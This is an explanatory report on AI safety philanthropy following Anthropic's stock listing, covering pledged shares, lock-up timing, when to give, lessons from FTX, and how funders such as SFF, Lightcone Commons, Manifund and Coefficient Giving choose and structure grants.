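The seven co-founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their equity covers about 1.35 billion shares. The share price reached $115 on the first day of trading, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026), and had touched $80.01 by the following Tuesday, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German stock market report. The value of the pledges therefore ranged from $108 billion to $155 billion over four trading days.

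The founders can also reduce, delay or revoke their pledges without breaking a contract. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), a summary of the company's filing with the US securities regulator, describes the pledges as non-binding promises to give the shares away "eventually". But the founders do not need to keep most of their shares to control the company. Each can sell or give away 98 per cent of the stock held at the listing before losing a vote in the special share that controls Anthropic.

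The founders already have some cash. Each planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the listing, worth roughly $280 million at the offer price. Their combined proceeds would be almost $2 billion before tax, slightly more than the $1.85 billion that the main AI safety funders expect to give in 2026.

Anthropic issued nearly 847 million shares, just under 5 per cent of the company, to its wholly owned Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's board may add up to another 2 per cent each time the share price rises by half, first at about $124.50, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. The company has said that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to particular groups of people, and gave the effect of AI on jobs as an example. The fund may not use the shares for political contributions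 or lobbying, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*. None of this commits the fund to AI safety, and Anthropic controls it, which matters for any grantee that studies or criticises the company.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme that matches gifts of shares. For each share they give, longer-serving employees get a match of three. Employees whose job offers date from 17 May 2024 or later get a match of one, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026). Anthropic reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimated the employees' own pledges at $23 billion, using a share price of about $95. At $83 a share, they would be worth about $20 billion.

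thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic employees receive votes on certain company matters almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged. Some may therefore have pledged partly for the votes and may be in no hurry to choose a charity.

Anthropic employees already gave some of their shares to charity in August, and the company matched them with about 28 million shares, which its board valued at $2 billion. The employees' own gifts were worth between about $0.7 billion, if every donor qualified for the three-to-one match, and about $2 billion, if every donor qualified only for one-to-one. The combined gifts therefore came to between $2.7 billion and $4 billion, more than the whole AI safety field expects to receive in 2026. Much of this money may still be in donor-advised funds, since Anthropic works with companies that provide them.

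### When the shares become available

Most of the rest has to wait for the end of the lock-up, an agreement that stops insiders from selling or transferring their shares for a fixed period after a listing. The Associated Press reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that they could sell 10 per cent on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the company's first results. After that, most will have to set the price and date of each sale in advance, many of them by at least 60 days.

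The largest single release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 and no later than 17 May. From the same date, the founders may transfer up to 29 per cent of their locked-up shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. That 29 per cent would be worth about $40 billion at the offer price. The rest of their holdings may stay locked until November 2027.

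Charities should therefore not expect much of the newly listed wealth before mid-2027. It could take longer, since employees and founders who are free to sell may still keep their shares or leave the proceeds in a donor-advised fund.

### How much might go to AI safety

The most widely quoted estimate of new AI philanthropy comes from Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. In May 2026 she calculated that the valuations of leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. The Associated Press called this "napkin math". The figure covers all causes, and what people actually give may differ from what they intend.

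The share of Anthropic's charitable money that will go to AI safety is unknown. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that much of it would go to AI safety research and to organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where a donation does the most good. But the movement also supports global health and animal welfare, and charities in both fields are preparing for the same donors. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health programmes, to $1 billion.

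If 5 per cent of Ransohoff's $37 billion went to AI safety, it would add $1.85 billion a year and double the field's expected giving for 2026. Even 1 per cent, or $370 million, would be more than any funder except Coefficient Giving expects to give this year.

### The return that would justify waiting

A calculation shows how strongly the decision depends on these guesses. Suppose, for illustration, that total annual giving to AI safety grows 2.7-fold in two years, from $1.85 billion to $5 billion. That would take an extra $3.15 billion a year, or about 8.5 per cent of Ransohoff's figure.

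Because funders pay for the best projects first, each further dollar does less good. If the value of a dollar falls in proportion to total giving, a dollar in two years will do as much good as 37 cents does now. To do as much good as giving now, a donor who waits would need each dollar to grow to $2.70, a return of about 64 per cent a year. If the value falls more slowly, with the square root of total giving, each dollar would need to grow to only $1.64, or about 28 per cent a year.

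The general formula is:

required annual return = (later giving ÷ giving now)^(k ÷ years) − 1

Here k is 1 if value falls in proportion to giving and 0.5 if it falls with the square root of giving. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions. All sums are in today's money, and the period is two years unless a row gives a different one.

| Assumption | Return needed if value falls in proportion | Return needed if value falls with the square root |
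|---|---|---|
| Giving falls to $1 billion | −26% | −14% |
| Giving stays at $1.85 billion | 0% | 0% |
| Giving rises to $3 billion | 27% | 13% |
| Giving rises to $5 billion | 64% | 28% |
| Giving rises to $10 billion | 132% | 52% |
| $5 billion, but there is twice as much good work to fund | 16% | 8% |
| $5 billion, and waiting makes the donor's grants 30% better | 44% | 12% |
| $5 billion, but only after five years | 22% | 10% |
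| $5 billion, with a 10% chance each year that the money comes too late to help | 83% | 42% |

US shares have returned roughly 7 per cent a year after inflation over the long run. At that rate, waiting two years is better than giving now only if total giving stays below about $2.1 billion under the first rule, or $2.4 billion under the second. Total giving roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, so a donor would need a specific reason to expect it to stay that low, such as a crash in the value of AI companies.

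The table's most plausible reason for waiting is growth in the amount of good work. If new organisations and experienced staff double what the field can usefully do, the required return under the square-root rule drops to 8 per cent, close to what an ordinary investment might earn. But somebody has to pay for that growth first, so the field won't expand if every donor waits.

Some investments have done far better than 7 per cent. Investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 for an Anthropic share in March 2025, so anyone who held one until the listing had almost 15 times as much to give. An employee who kept shares instead of donating them early did better than every figure in the table. But past growth is a poor guide, because another 15-fold rise would make Anthropic worth about $22 trillion. In the $5 billion case, waiting two years is better than giving now only if the share price rises from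 $83 to about $136 under the square-root rule, or $224 under the other rule.

AI shares also tend to rise when other AI safety donors are getting richer, which is when an extra dollar does the least good. If the shares crash, those donors will have less to give and an extra dollar will do more good, but a donor who holds the same shares will have lost money too. A donor who wants to be able to help after a crash should therefore keep unspent money in other assets. One argument for holding AI shares is that they may do well because AI is advancing quickly, and safety work may then be more urgent.

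The relevant total is giving to the kind of work the donor wants to support. Anthropic's staff may fund a great deal of technical research but give much less to groups that campaign against AI companies, and the Public Benefit Fund cannot pay for lobbying. The income of such groups may therefore change little. For a donor who supports them, the $1.85 billion row is the closest guide, and the choice of when to give depends more on how soon the work has to happen.

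### The cost of relying on promised money

An earlier surge in AI safety funding ended badly. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and others made rich by his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Its staff hoped to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By September the fund had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. On 10 November its staff resigned and warned that many promised grants would probably go unpaid. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

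Grantees that had hired staff or signed leases because of those promises had to find the money elsewhere, and many applied to the same few remaining funders at once. Some people had left secure jobs to start projects and could not easily return to them.

Grantees that had already been paid faced clawbacks, which are demands from a bankrupt company's administrators to return payments it made before it failed. Under US bankruptcy law, administrators can recover payments that an insolvent company made in the two years before bankruptcy without getting fair value in return, and some state laws cover a longer period. A charity gives nothing of equal value in exchange for a donation, so it may have to repay money it accepted in good faith. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $26.8 million, which was everything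 it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

Anthropic's position is different. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) points out that the new fortunes rest on real companies with real revenue. A fall in Anthropic's share price would not by itself let anyone reclaim an earlier gift, because clawbacks generally require the giver to be insolvent or to have committed fraud. But the risk of unpaid promises is much closer to its 2022 level. A founder can withdraw a pledge, and the shares a donor planned to sell to fund a promised grant may no longer cover it.

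### Rules for donors and grantees

A donor who expects a large increase in funding should give first to work that takes a long time to build, such as training managers or starting a laboratory, because early money spent there does the most to make later money useful. The donor can reasonably hold back a reserve for events nobody can foresee, but should set a date for spending it and write down what would justify spending it sooner. Without a date, the donor can easily end up never giving the money.

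Donors should promise only what they could still pay after a market crash. Someone who offers $10 million over three years should hold $10 million in cash or safe bonds, or pay it all at the start. If part of the money depends on selling shares, the grantee needs to know which part. A conditional offer can still help an organisation plan, as long as everyone understands that the money may not come.

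Grantees need some rules of their own:

- Hire permanent staff and sign leases only against money in the bank or grants with a signed agreement and a payment date. Treat pledges and encouraging conversations as worth nothing until then.
- Ask what each funder's wealth depends on. Two funders who both rely on Anthropic's share price offer less protection than they seem to.
- Keep enough in reserve to finish current work, or to close it down properly, if the largest funder stops paying.
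- If a funder gets into serious financial trouble, stop spending its money and get legal advice before paying out any more of it.

An organisation can still prepare for money that may not come, if the preparation is cheap or useful anyway. It can write job descriptions, keep in touch with strong candidates it could not afford to hire, and work out what it would do with twice its budget. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households through their mobile phones, spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth. It then secured investment for a supply chain that could provide many more phones. Its chief executive, Nick Allardice, told the Associated Press that he was cautiously optimistic about the new donors but could not know what they would do.

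## Choosing a route for the money

A donor who has decided to give this year must still choose who will pick the grants. Donors who pick the grants themselves pay no fees, but the work takes a lot of time. If someone else picks them, the donor depends on that person's judgement and, on some routes, cannot overrule it.

The table compares the main routes as of 1 November 2026. Most of the terms come from Manifund, which runs one of the routes. Regranting means giving chosen individuals a budget from which each can make grants on their own.

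| Route | Minimum gift | Fee | Speed | Donor's control | Typical grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gift | None | None | As fast as the donor decides | Complete | Any size |
| Pooled fund: Transformative AI Fund | None listed | None listed | 6 to 8 weeks, currently longer | None after giving | $10,000 to $150,000 |
| Pooled fund: Longview's private funds | $100,000 | None listed | Not published | None after giving | Not published |
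| Donor advisor: Coefficient Giving | $250,000 a year | None listed | Varies | Final decision | $12,000 to $160 million in its own grantmaking |
| Donor advisor: Longview | $1 million a year | None listed | Varies | Final decision | Not published |
| Regranting: Manifund | None fixed | 5% | Days to weeks | Chooses the regrantors | About $15,000 on average |
| S-process: Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | By arrangement | None listed | About 5 months | Final decision | About $240,000 (median in 2025) |
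| S-process: Lightcone Commons | $100,000 a year | 5% | About 2 months | Final decision | No results yet |
| Own staff | Several million dollars a year in practice | Salaries and overheads | Depends on the staff | Complete | Any size |

Where the table lists no fee, a donor should ask who pays the staff. Coefficient Giving can offer far more research than anyone else, with 43 people on its AI teams compared with 10 in Longview's AI programme. But its staff already direct more than half of the field's money, so a new donor who follows their advice adds funding but no independent judgement about how to spend it.

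### How the S-process works

The S-process lets a funder draw on several evaluators without promising any of them a fixed budget. The AI researcher Andrew Critch developed it with Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure. The S stands for "simulation", according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described the steps when it announced its second round of that year:

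1. For each applicant, every evaluator draws a curve showing how much good an extra dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve normally falls, because an organisation spends its first money on its best plans.
2. Software allocates money on behalf of each evaluator in turn, using that evaluator's curves to decide which applicant comes next.
3. The evaluators vote on what to discuss, argue about it in meetings and redraw their curves. The software then recalculates the grants.
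4. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, to show how much good the next dollar would do in each one's hands.
5. The funder adjusts the results and makes the final decision, which can include grants the process did not recommend.

Suppose a funder has $600,000 and at first trusts two evaluators, Ana and Ben, equally. The applicants are a testing lab, a training course and a policy group. The table shows how much each evaluator, using their own scale, values each successive $100,000.

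| Evaluator and applicant | First $100,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: lab | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Ana: course | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana: policy group | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: lab | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben: course | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: policy group | 9 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the lab, a grant she values at 10. Ben gives $100,000 to the policy group, which he values at 9. On their second turns they give the same amounts to the same applicants, and Ana values her grant at 7 while Ben values his at 8. Ana would value a third $100,000 for the lab at only 4, so she gives it to the course instead, where she values it at 6. Ben gives his third $100,000 to the policy group, which he also values at 6. The lab ends up with $200,000, the course with $100,000 and the policy group with $300,000.

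The policy group gets the most money even though Ana thinks it is barely worth funding. SFF wants this kind of result, so it designed the process to favour applicants that at least one evaluator is excited about, even if the others are not. Averaging Ana's and Ben's values would instead give the lab $300,000 and the policy group $200,000. SFF has also used such an average as an extra simulated evaluator alongside the real ones.

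Now suppose Ben learns during the discussion that another funder has promised the policy group most of its budget. He still values its first $100,000 at 9, but now values the second at 1 and the rest at zero. He therefore spends his last two turns on the lab, which gets $400,000, while the course and the policy group get $100,000 each. Suppose the funder then decides Ana has the better judgement and gives her Ben's last turn. She spends it on the course, so the lab gets $300,000, the course $200,000 and the policy group $100,000.

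One fact about another funder cost the policy group $200,000, so the process depends heavily on what evaluators know about each applicant's other income. Evaluators also have a reason to bluff. Ben likes the lab too, but in the first calculation Ana pays for it, so he doesn't have to. An evaluator who expects someone else to fund a popular applicant could understate its value and save the money for a personal favourite.

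Real evaluators disagree as sharply as Ana and Ben. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), one group of three evaluators recommended $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, while a group of six recommended $46,000.

### Speculation Grants

A round takes months, so SFF also makes faster awards called Speculation Grants. About 40 people, called Speculators, each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 and can approve grants alone. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval.

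If the main round later recommends money for the same organisation, SFF subtracts the early grant from that amount. If the round recommends less than the early grant, the organisation keeps the whole early grant. In 2025 SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, had an early grant of $80,000 before the round recommended $1.5 million. The Center for AI Safety had an early grant of $433,911, more than the $289,000 the round recommended.

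A Speculation Grant is also the usual way into the main round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that more than 95 per cent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one. That figure reflects how rarely applications without a Speculation Grant reach the evaluators, not an applicant's chance of success.

### The 2026 main round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants in its 2026 main round, an average of about $550,000 each. The total was more than twice the upper estimate of $28 million in its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, and Tallinn's share alone exceeded that estimate.

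The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) often gives more than it predicts. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows that every main round from late 2022 to 2024 exceeded its estimate, although one did so only because SFF counted $9.6 million from a separate programme. The 2025 round also exceeded its estimate. Anyone judging an applicant's funding gap should therefore treat SFF's estimate as a low guess.

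The split between evaluators was more surprising. SFF had divided them into a main track of six people and two specialised tracks, Freedom and Fairness, with three people each.

| Evaluators | Estimate ($ million) | Recommended ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Main track | 10 to 20 | 13.49 |
| Freedom track | 2 to 4 | 31.22 |
| Fairness track | 2 to 4 | 8.02 |
| Simulated average evaluator | None | 10.40 |

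The three Freedom evaluators account for almost half of the money. The track names explain little of this, because evaluators can recommend applicants from any track. The funders decide how much to rely on each evaluator, and in 2026 they evidently relied heavily on these three.

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) runs the process. In September its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, said that the way SFC had run the round had caused confusion, angered some evaluators and delayed decisions. SFC also refused to forward some recommended grants, which means that the organisers, and not only the funders, can block a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that SFC may refuse to handle a grant, most likely when it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit.

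SFC set up a panel of nine outside organisations for disputed cases and asked them for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. SFC had wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto grants, and later said that the panel only gives advice. SFC has named four of the nine organisations. One of the four, FAR.AI, has received SFF money, so applicants have good reason to ask who is judging them.

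An evaluator from the round criticised it in more detail in *SFF is very suboptimal*, written before the funders had made their decisions. SFF had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. The software had many bugs, and people often read AI summaries because the applications were so long. Some evaluators' curves did not match their beliefs. One experienced evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, and the evaluator changed some of them after the critic objected. Another evaluator from the round endorsed the whole post.

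SFF's staff replied that evaluators had to skim about 200 proposals but only had to form opinions on 50. They found that the software had reverted one note to an earlier version and cut three others short, and they offered to help restore them. Even by SFF's account, an evaluator working 30 hours would have had at most 36 minutes for each of those 50 proposals, including meetings. That is enough time to spot an excellent applicant in a field the evaluator knows well, but hardly enough to check a budget.

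The critic still guessed that SFF's grants produce more than half the value a better system could achieve with the same money. This is one person's impression, but that person had seen the applications.

### Lightcone Commons

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to open a redesigned S-process to more donors. SFF has taken on funders besides Tallinn, including the Future of Life Institute in 2023 and Moskovitz in 2026, but it doesn't advertise for them. Lightcone Commons welcomes anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year and has a real chance of giving $50,000 in the next round.

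Funders can see all the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit any money. Habryka estimates that deciding takes two or three hours for a funder who brings a trusted evaluator, about 10 for one who needs to learn which evaluators to trust, and about 50 for one who wants to choose every grant personally. Once funders confirm their final amounts, they have two months to pay. Lightcone Commons bans funders who miss that deadline from future rounds.

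When two funders want to support the same project, the platform also splits the cost between them in proportion to their total budgets. A donor with $250,000 who agrees with a $10 million donor about a $100,000 project pays only about $2,400. This is fairer than leaving the whole cost to whoever commits first. But if the larger donor would have paid for everything, the smaller donor's $2,400 just gives the larger one that much more to spend on something else. A small donor makes more difference by funding a project that the large donors don't want to fund.

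Lightcone Commons doesn't let evaluators or funders block one another's grants. Habryka can refuse to send a grant through his own organisations, but the donor can still pay the recipient directly. Funders can also give individuals a budget for immediate grants, much as SFF does with Speculation Grants. One person with such a budget has published *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, which helps other donors decide whether to add to that budget.

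Donors pay a 5 per cent fee on top of their grants, although large donors pay less. The platform receives 3 percentage points of the fee and the evaluators receive 2. On the $45 million expected for the first round, the evaluators' share would be at most $900,000, or an average of $60,000 for each of the 15 people confirmed. Evaluators earn more if they persuade funders to follow their advice, whether or not it is good. Some also lead organisations that rely on grants. For example, SFF recommended $1.3 million in 2025 for the nonprofit of Habryka, one of the evaluators. A donor should ask how the platform handles these conflicts of interest.

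Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, and Habryka had promised recommendations by about 23 October. By 1 November, Lightcone Commons had not published a list of grants or a final total. The funders have apparently made their decisions, because Manifold Markets, a forecasting platform, announced that it would receive $275,000 from them. The expected total of $45 million is well above the $15 million to $25 million that Habryka predicted at launch. Lightcone Commons now wants to run a round every month, but it has not yet shown that it can publish the results on time.

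### Regranting and the Timaeus grant

Manifund has run a regranting programme for AI safety every year since 2023. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows that 22 regrantors have made 331 grants, worth $5.1 million in total, to 201 projects. The regrantors make their decisions in public and usually give their reasons.

The programme's best-known success is Timaeus, a research group that studies how AI models develop during training. Four regrantors gave it $143,000 in August 2023 to get started. Timaeus grew and later merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. While raising money for its 2026 programme, Manifund valued the early grant as if it had bought a share in a start-up. It calculated that this stake had grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the entire regranting programme had given away.

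This calculation measures how much money other people later gave, which is a weak guide to how much the research reduced risk. It also credits the regrantors with all of that money. SFF recommended $426,000 for Timaeus in its second 2023 round, so another large funder was willing to fund it at around the same time. SFF may have been more willing because Timaeus already existed, though nobody can say how much more. But if about a third of the $7.6 million would have come anyway, then by Manifund's figures the grant no longer repays the cost of the whole programme.

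Manifund describes five other successes, of which the smallest is the most convincing. A regrantor paid $7,200 for five weeks of work by Rob Long, an AI consciousness researcher who would otherwise have spent the time applying for jobs. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. A large foundation would struggle to make such a small grant at a reasonable cost. The $335,000 for Apollo Research is a weaker example, as Manifund partly concedes, because Apollo already had $2 million from other funders.

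The six examples received about 15 per cent of the programme's money. A few big successes can justify many failures, as in venture capital, but Manifund chose these examples after seeing how they turned out. They show that regrantors can find good projects early, but they are weak evidence of what the next $100,000 will achieve, especially with different regrantors. A fairer test would be for an outsider to assess what every grant from 2023 led to.

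More recent grants have also been less adventurous than advertised. Regrantors gave away $2 million in the 2025 cycle, which ran until mid-2026. A quarter of it went to Forethought and Lightcone Infrastructure, which other funders already knew well. Those grants may have been good, but a donor could have made them without a regrantor.

### Where small applicants go now

For years the Long-Term Future Fund was an obvious place for an independent researcher to apply. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, with a median response time of 29 days. It gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024. Its public database shows only 20 grants for 2025, totaling $1.2 million.

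When EA Funds closed the fund in August 2026, the departing managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to policy. Several planned to continue part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons, which allows all three. The fund had stopped being a major source of money well before it closed.

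Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, also supports individuals and new organisations and has a full-time head. By 1 November it had not published any grants, and its application form warned of slower responses than usual. Small applicants now have several other options:

- **A short project, event or trip:** BlueDot's Rapid Grants of up to $20,000 take about 15 minutes to apply for.
- **A move into full-time AI safety work:** BlueDot's Career Transition Grants generally start at $20,000 and go up to $200,000. Decisions take 12 days on average. Coefficient Giving closed its own programme of this kind in September and sends applicants to BlueDot.
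- **A new organisation:** BlueDot's Seed Grants offer $20,000 to $200,000, with a decision in about four weeks. The GTR AI Safety Fund aims to give a first response within 21 days.
- **An unusual idea:** Anyone can post a proposal on Manifund. In 2026 Manifund also helped the researcher Leo Gao run a programme of $10,000 grants, mainly for technical work. He wanted ideas that other funders might hesitate to support.
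- **Longer or more expensive work:** Lightcone Commons accepts individuals, charities and companies. SFF accepts individuals only if an established charity agrees to receive the money for them.

Someone who needs $5,000 is probably better off than before, because BlueDot decides in days. An experienced independent researcher who needs another year's salary has a harder time, because BlueDot's grants are mainly for newcomers and new projects, and the Long-Term Future Fund's successor has no public record yet. BlueDot gets much of its money from Coefficient Giving, so a second source of small grants would protect applicants if that support ended.

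### What to do with $10,000, $250,000 or $10 million

A donor with $10,000 should usually give directly. The sum makes little difference to a large laboratory but can pay for an entire small project, and the donor may know a person or local group that no grantmaker has met. US donors who want a tax deduction have to give through a charity, because gifts to individuals do not qualify. A donor without such contacts can start with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which lists organisations that evaluators would have given more money. Their needs may have changed since then, so the donor should check what each one needs today. A donor with only an hour to spend could choose a Manifund regrantor whose past grants look sensible, at a cost of about $500.

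At $250,000 a year, it is reasonable for the donor to spend a few days on the decision. The donor could learn from a Lightcone Commons round by reading the applications and evaluations, and can leave without giving anything. The fee on $250,000 of grants would be $12,500. Until the first results are out, it would be sensible to give only part of the money through the round. The rest could go to one or two organisations the donor has checked personally. A conversation with Coefficient Giving is also worthwhile, if only to find out which of its favourite grantees want a wider range of donors.

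A donor with $10 million a year can use every route, and should consider hiring a grantmaker. If that person costs $250,000 a year including overheads, that is 2.5 per cent of the money, half of Lightcone Commons' standard fee. For a donor giving $1 million, the same person would cost 25 per cent. An employee can follow grantees from year to year and negotiate in private, which the critic of SFF's process says that process cannot do. But good candidates are scarce, and a lone grantmaker has nobody to catch mistakes. Longview could advise the donor for the first year, during recruitment. The new grantmaker could then join Lightcone Commons as the donor's own evaluator, able to see other people's assessments but not obliged to follow them.

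## Choosing grants and setting their terms

Grantmakers have to find projects, check them and agree on terms. Much of the public detail about how AI safety funders do this comes from Coefficient Giving. Its posts describe how its process is meant to work, which may differ from what individual grantees experienced.

### Finding projects

The easiest way to find a project is to wait for people to apply. An investigator can suggest changes to a proposal but can choose only among the ideas people send. Renewals also take relatively little time, because the funder knows the team and can see what it did with the last grant. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* notes that a renewal is sometimes faster and simpler than the first investigation.

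A renewal is also a good time to discuss a bigger plan. Many nonprofits ask only for what they think they can get, according to *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019), which was adapted from Open Philanthropy's internal guidance for staff. When staff asked applicants what they would do with twice the money, they usually said they had never thought about it. The question often led to a better grant, but it also puts pressure on applicants, because few directors want to tell their main funder that they would rather stay small.

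Creating an organisation, which Coefficient Giving calls active grantmaking, takes the most staff time. Once staff have found a founder, they reshape the plan around that person's strengths. In late 2025 the funder listed work for which it lacked promising applications, such as tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour in real use and ways for rival companies or countries to calm a crisis. It said its earlier attempts to create organisations had been a great success, but it didn't name any or say how many hours they took, so outsiders can't tell whether the extra staff time is worthwhile.

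Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for founders, relies partly on other people to find candidates. According to *About Project Tailwind*, the funder is recruiting talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals and holding pitch days with other organisations. Scouts may find people whom the funder's staff would never meet, but staff still have to vet them.

Funders may also be too generous to projects that were their own idea, because closing one means admitting that the idea was wrong. A donor who had no part in the idea can judge the project more impartially.

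### From first contact to payment

The table shows the usual steps at Coefficient Giving. Payment times are medians for 2024.

| Stage | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Strong interest | An investigator talks to the possible grantee, and a senior colleague agrees to go further | Not stated |
| Investigation | The investigator examines the plan, the budget and the likely problems | 1 to 3 months, or 4 to 6 for complex and multi-year grants |
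| Conditional approval | The investigator makes the case in writing, and approvers discuss it | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Formal approval and payment | The charity or foundation that holds the money makes legal checks and pays | 22 days for US nonprofits and individuals, 40 for foreign nonprofits, 50 for US universities, 76 for foreign universities |
| Follow-up | The investigator asks how the work is going | Commonly every 6 months |

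Coefficient Giving eventually pays more than 99.5 per cent of the grants it conditionally approves, and most of the exceptions are grants that the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. A grantee can reasonably start interviewing people once its grant is conditionally approved.

The first stage is meant partly to protect applicants, so staff try not to ask for detailed documents until a senior colleague thinks the grant has a good chance. A typical investigation still takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. At $50 an hour that is $1,000, which is a tenth of a $10,000 grant but only 0.1% of a $1 million grant. When Simply Secure interviewed another funder's grantees, more than two-thirds complained that the process was long, difficult and opaque. Small funders should ask for much less, or pay applicants for their time, as GiveWell may sometimes do.

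Levine advises giving a lot of weight to the person in charge. Open Philanthropy preferred to find people who shared its goals and let them work out the details, since they usually knew the work better than the funder did. This approach suits new organisations, which have little else for a funder to judge. For example, a newly founded organisation won't have the audited accounts that the MacArthur Foundation asks applicants for.

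For an organisation that serves other organisations, such as a training provider, Levine suggests asking the intended users whether they would rather have the money themselves. If most of them would, the service may not be worth its cost.

**What would happen without the money.** Levine also suggests asking why the applicant can't pay for the project with money it already has. Suppose a laboratory has $2 million it can spend freely and has set aside $200,000 of it for a testing project. A donor then gives $200,000 restricted to that project, and the laboratory moves its own $200,000 to other work. The donor has in effect paid for that other work, and should find out what it is.

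Toner explains in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that a funder can also offer only part of the money to test whether other funders would have supported the project anyway. If they quickly supply the rest, they might have paid for everything. But they may also have joined because of the first grant, and if nobody joins, the applicant is left with only part of its budget.

**Possible harm.** Open Philanthropy asked its investigators to write down the best argument that a grant would achieve nothing. AI safety donors should also write down how the grant could do harm. Safety research can make AI models more capable, a published test can show people how to misuse a model, and a clumsy campaign can turn a political party against AI safety. Some harms are hard to foresee. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI still attracts criticism, including from a commenter on Coefficient Giving's May 2026 job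 advertisement.

### Hits-based giving

Hits-based giving means accepting that most grants will fail, as long as a few large successes make up for the failures. Open Philanthropy adopted the approach in 2016, and the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund of Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on giving, also uses the term, according to Giving What We Can's *Election Candidate*.

The contraceptive pill is a favourite example, because one heiress, Katharine McCormick, paid for most of the early research. Such stories show that one donor can have an enormous effect, but they don't show how often this happens, since hardly anyone writes about the donors whose risky projects failed. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out.

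Suppose a donor is considering a $150,000 seed grant for a new research group. The donor thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a result they would value at $10 million, and a 95 per cent chance of nothing useful. The expected value is the average result if the donor could make the same bet many times:

0.05 × $10,000,000 = $500,000

That is $3.33 for every dollar granted, so the grant looks good even though it will probably fail. But that figure depends on the 5 per cent, which is a guess.

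| Chance of success | Expected value | Value per dollar granted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $50,000 | $0.33 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $0.67 |
| 1.5% | $150,000 | $1.00 |
| 3% | $300,000 | $2.00 |
| 5% | $500,000 | $3.33 |
| 10% | $1,000,000 | $6.67 |

The grant breaks even at a 1.5 per cent chance of success, but a donor who could get $3 of value per dollar from another grant needs a chance of at least 4.5 per cent here. Hardly anyone can tell a 4 per cent chance from a 5 per cent one.

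It helps to split the guess into steps. The 5 per cent might come from a 50 per cent chance that the group hires the researcher it needs, a 40 per cent chance that the method then works, and a 25 per cent chance that an AI company then uses it. If each of those guesses is 10 percentage points too high, a mistake that would not look serious alone, the real chance is 1.8 per cent and the expected value falls to $180,000.

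The calculation also leaves out harm and other funders. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of harm that the donor would pay $10 million to avoid. That takes $200,000 off the expected value. If there is also an even chance that someone else would have funded the same work, the remaining $300,000 halves to $150,000, exactly what the grant costs. (The other funder would then have money left for something else, which this ignores.)

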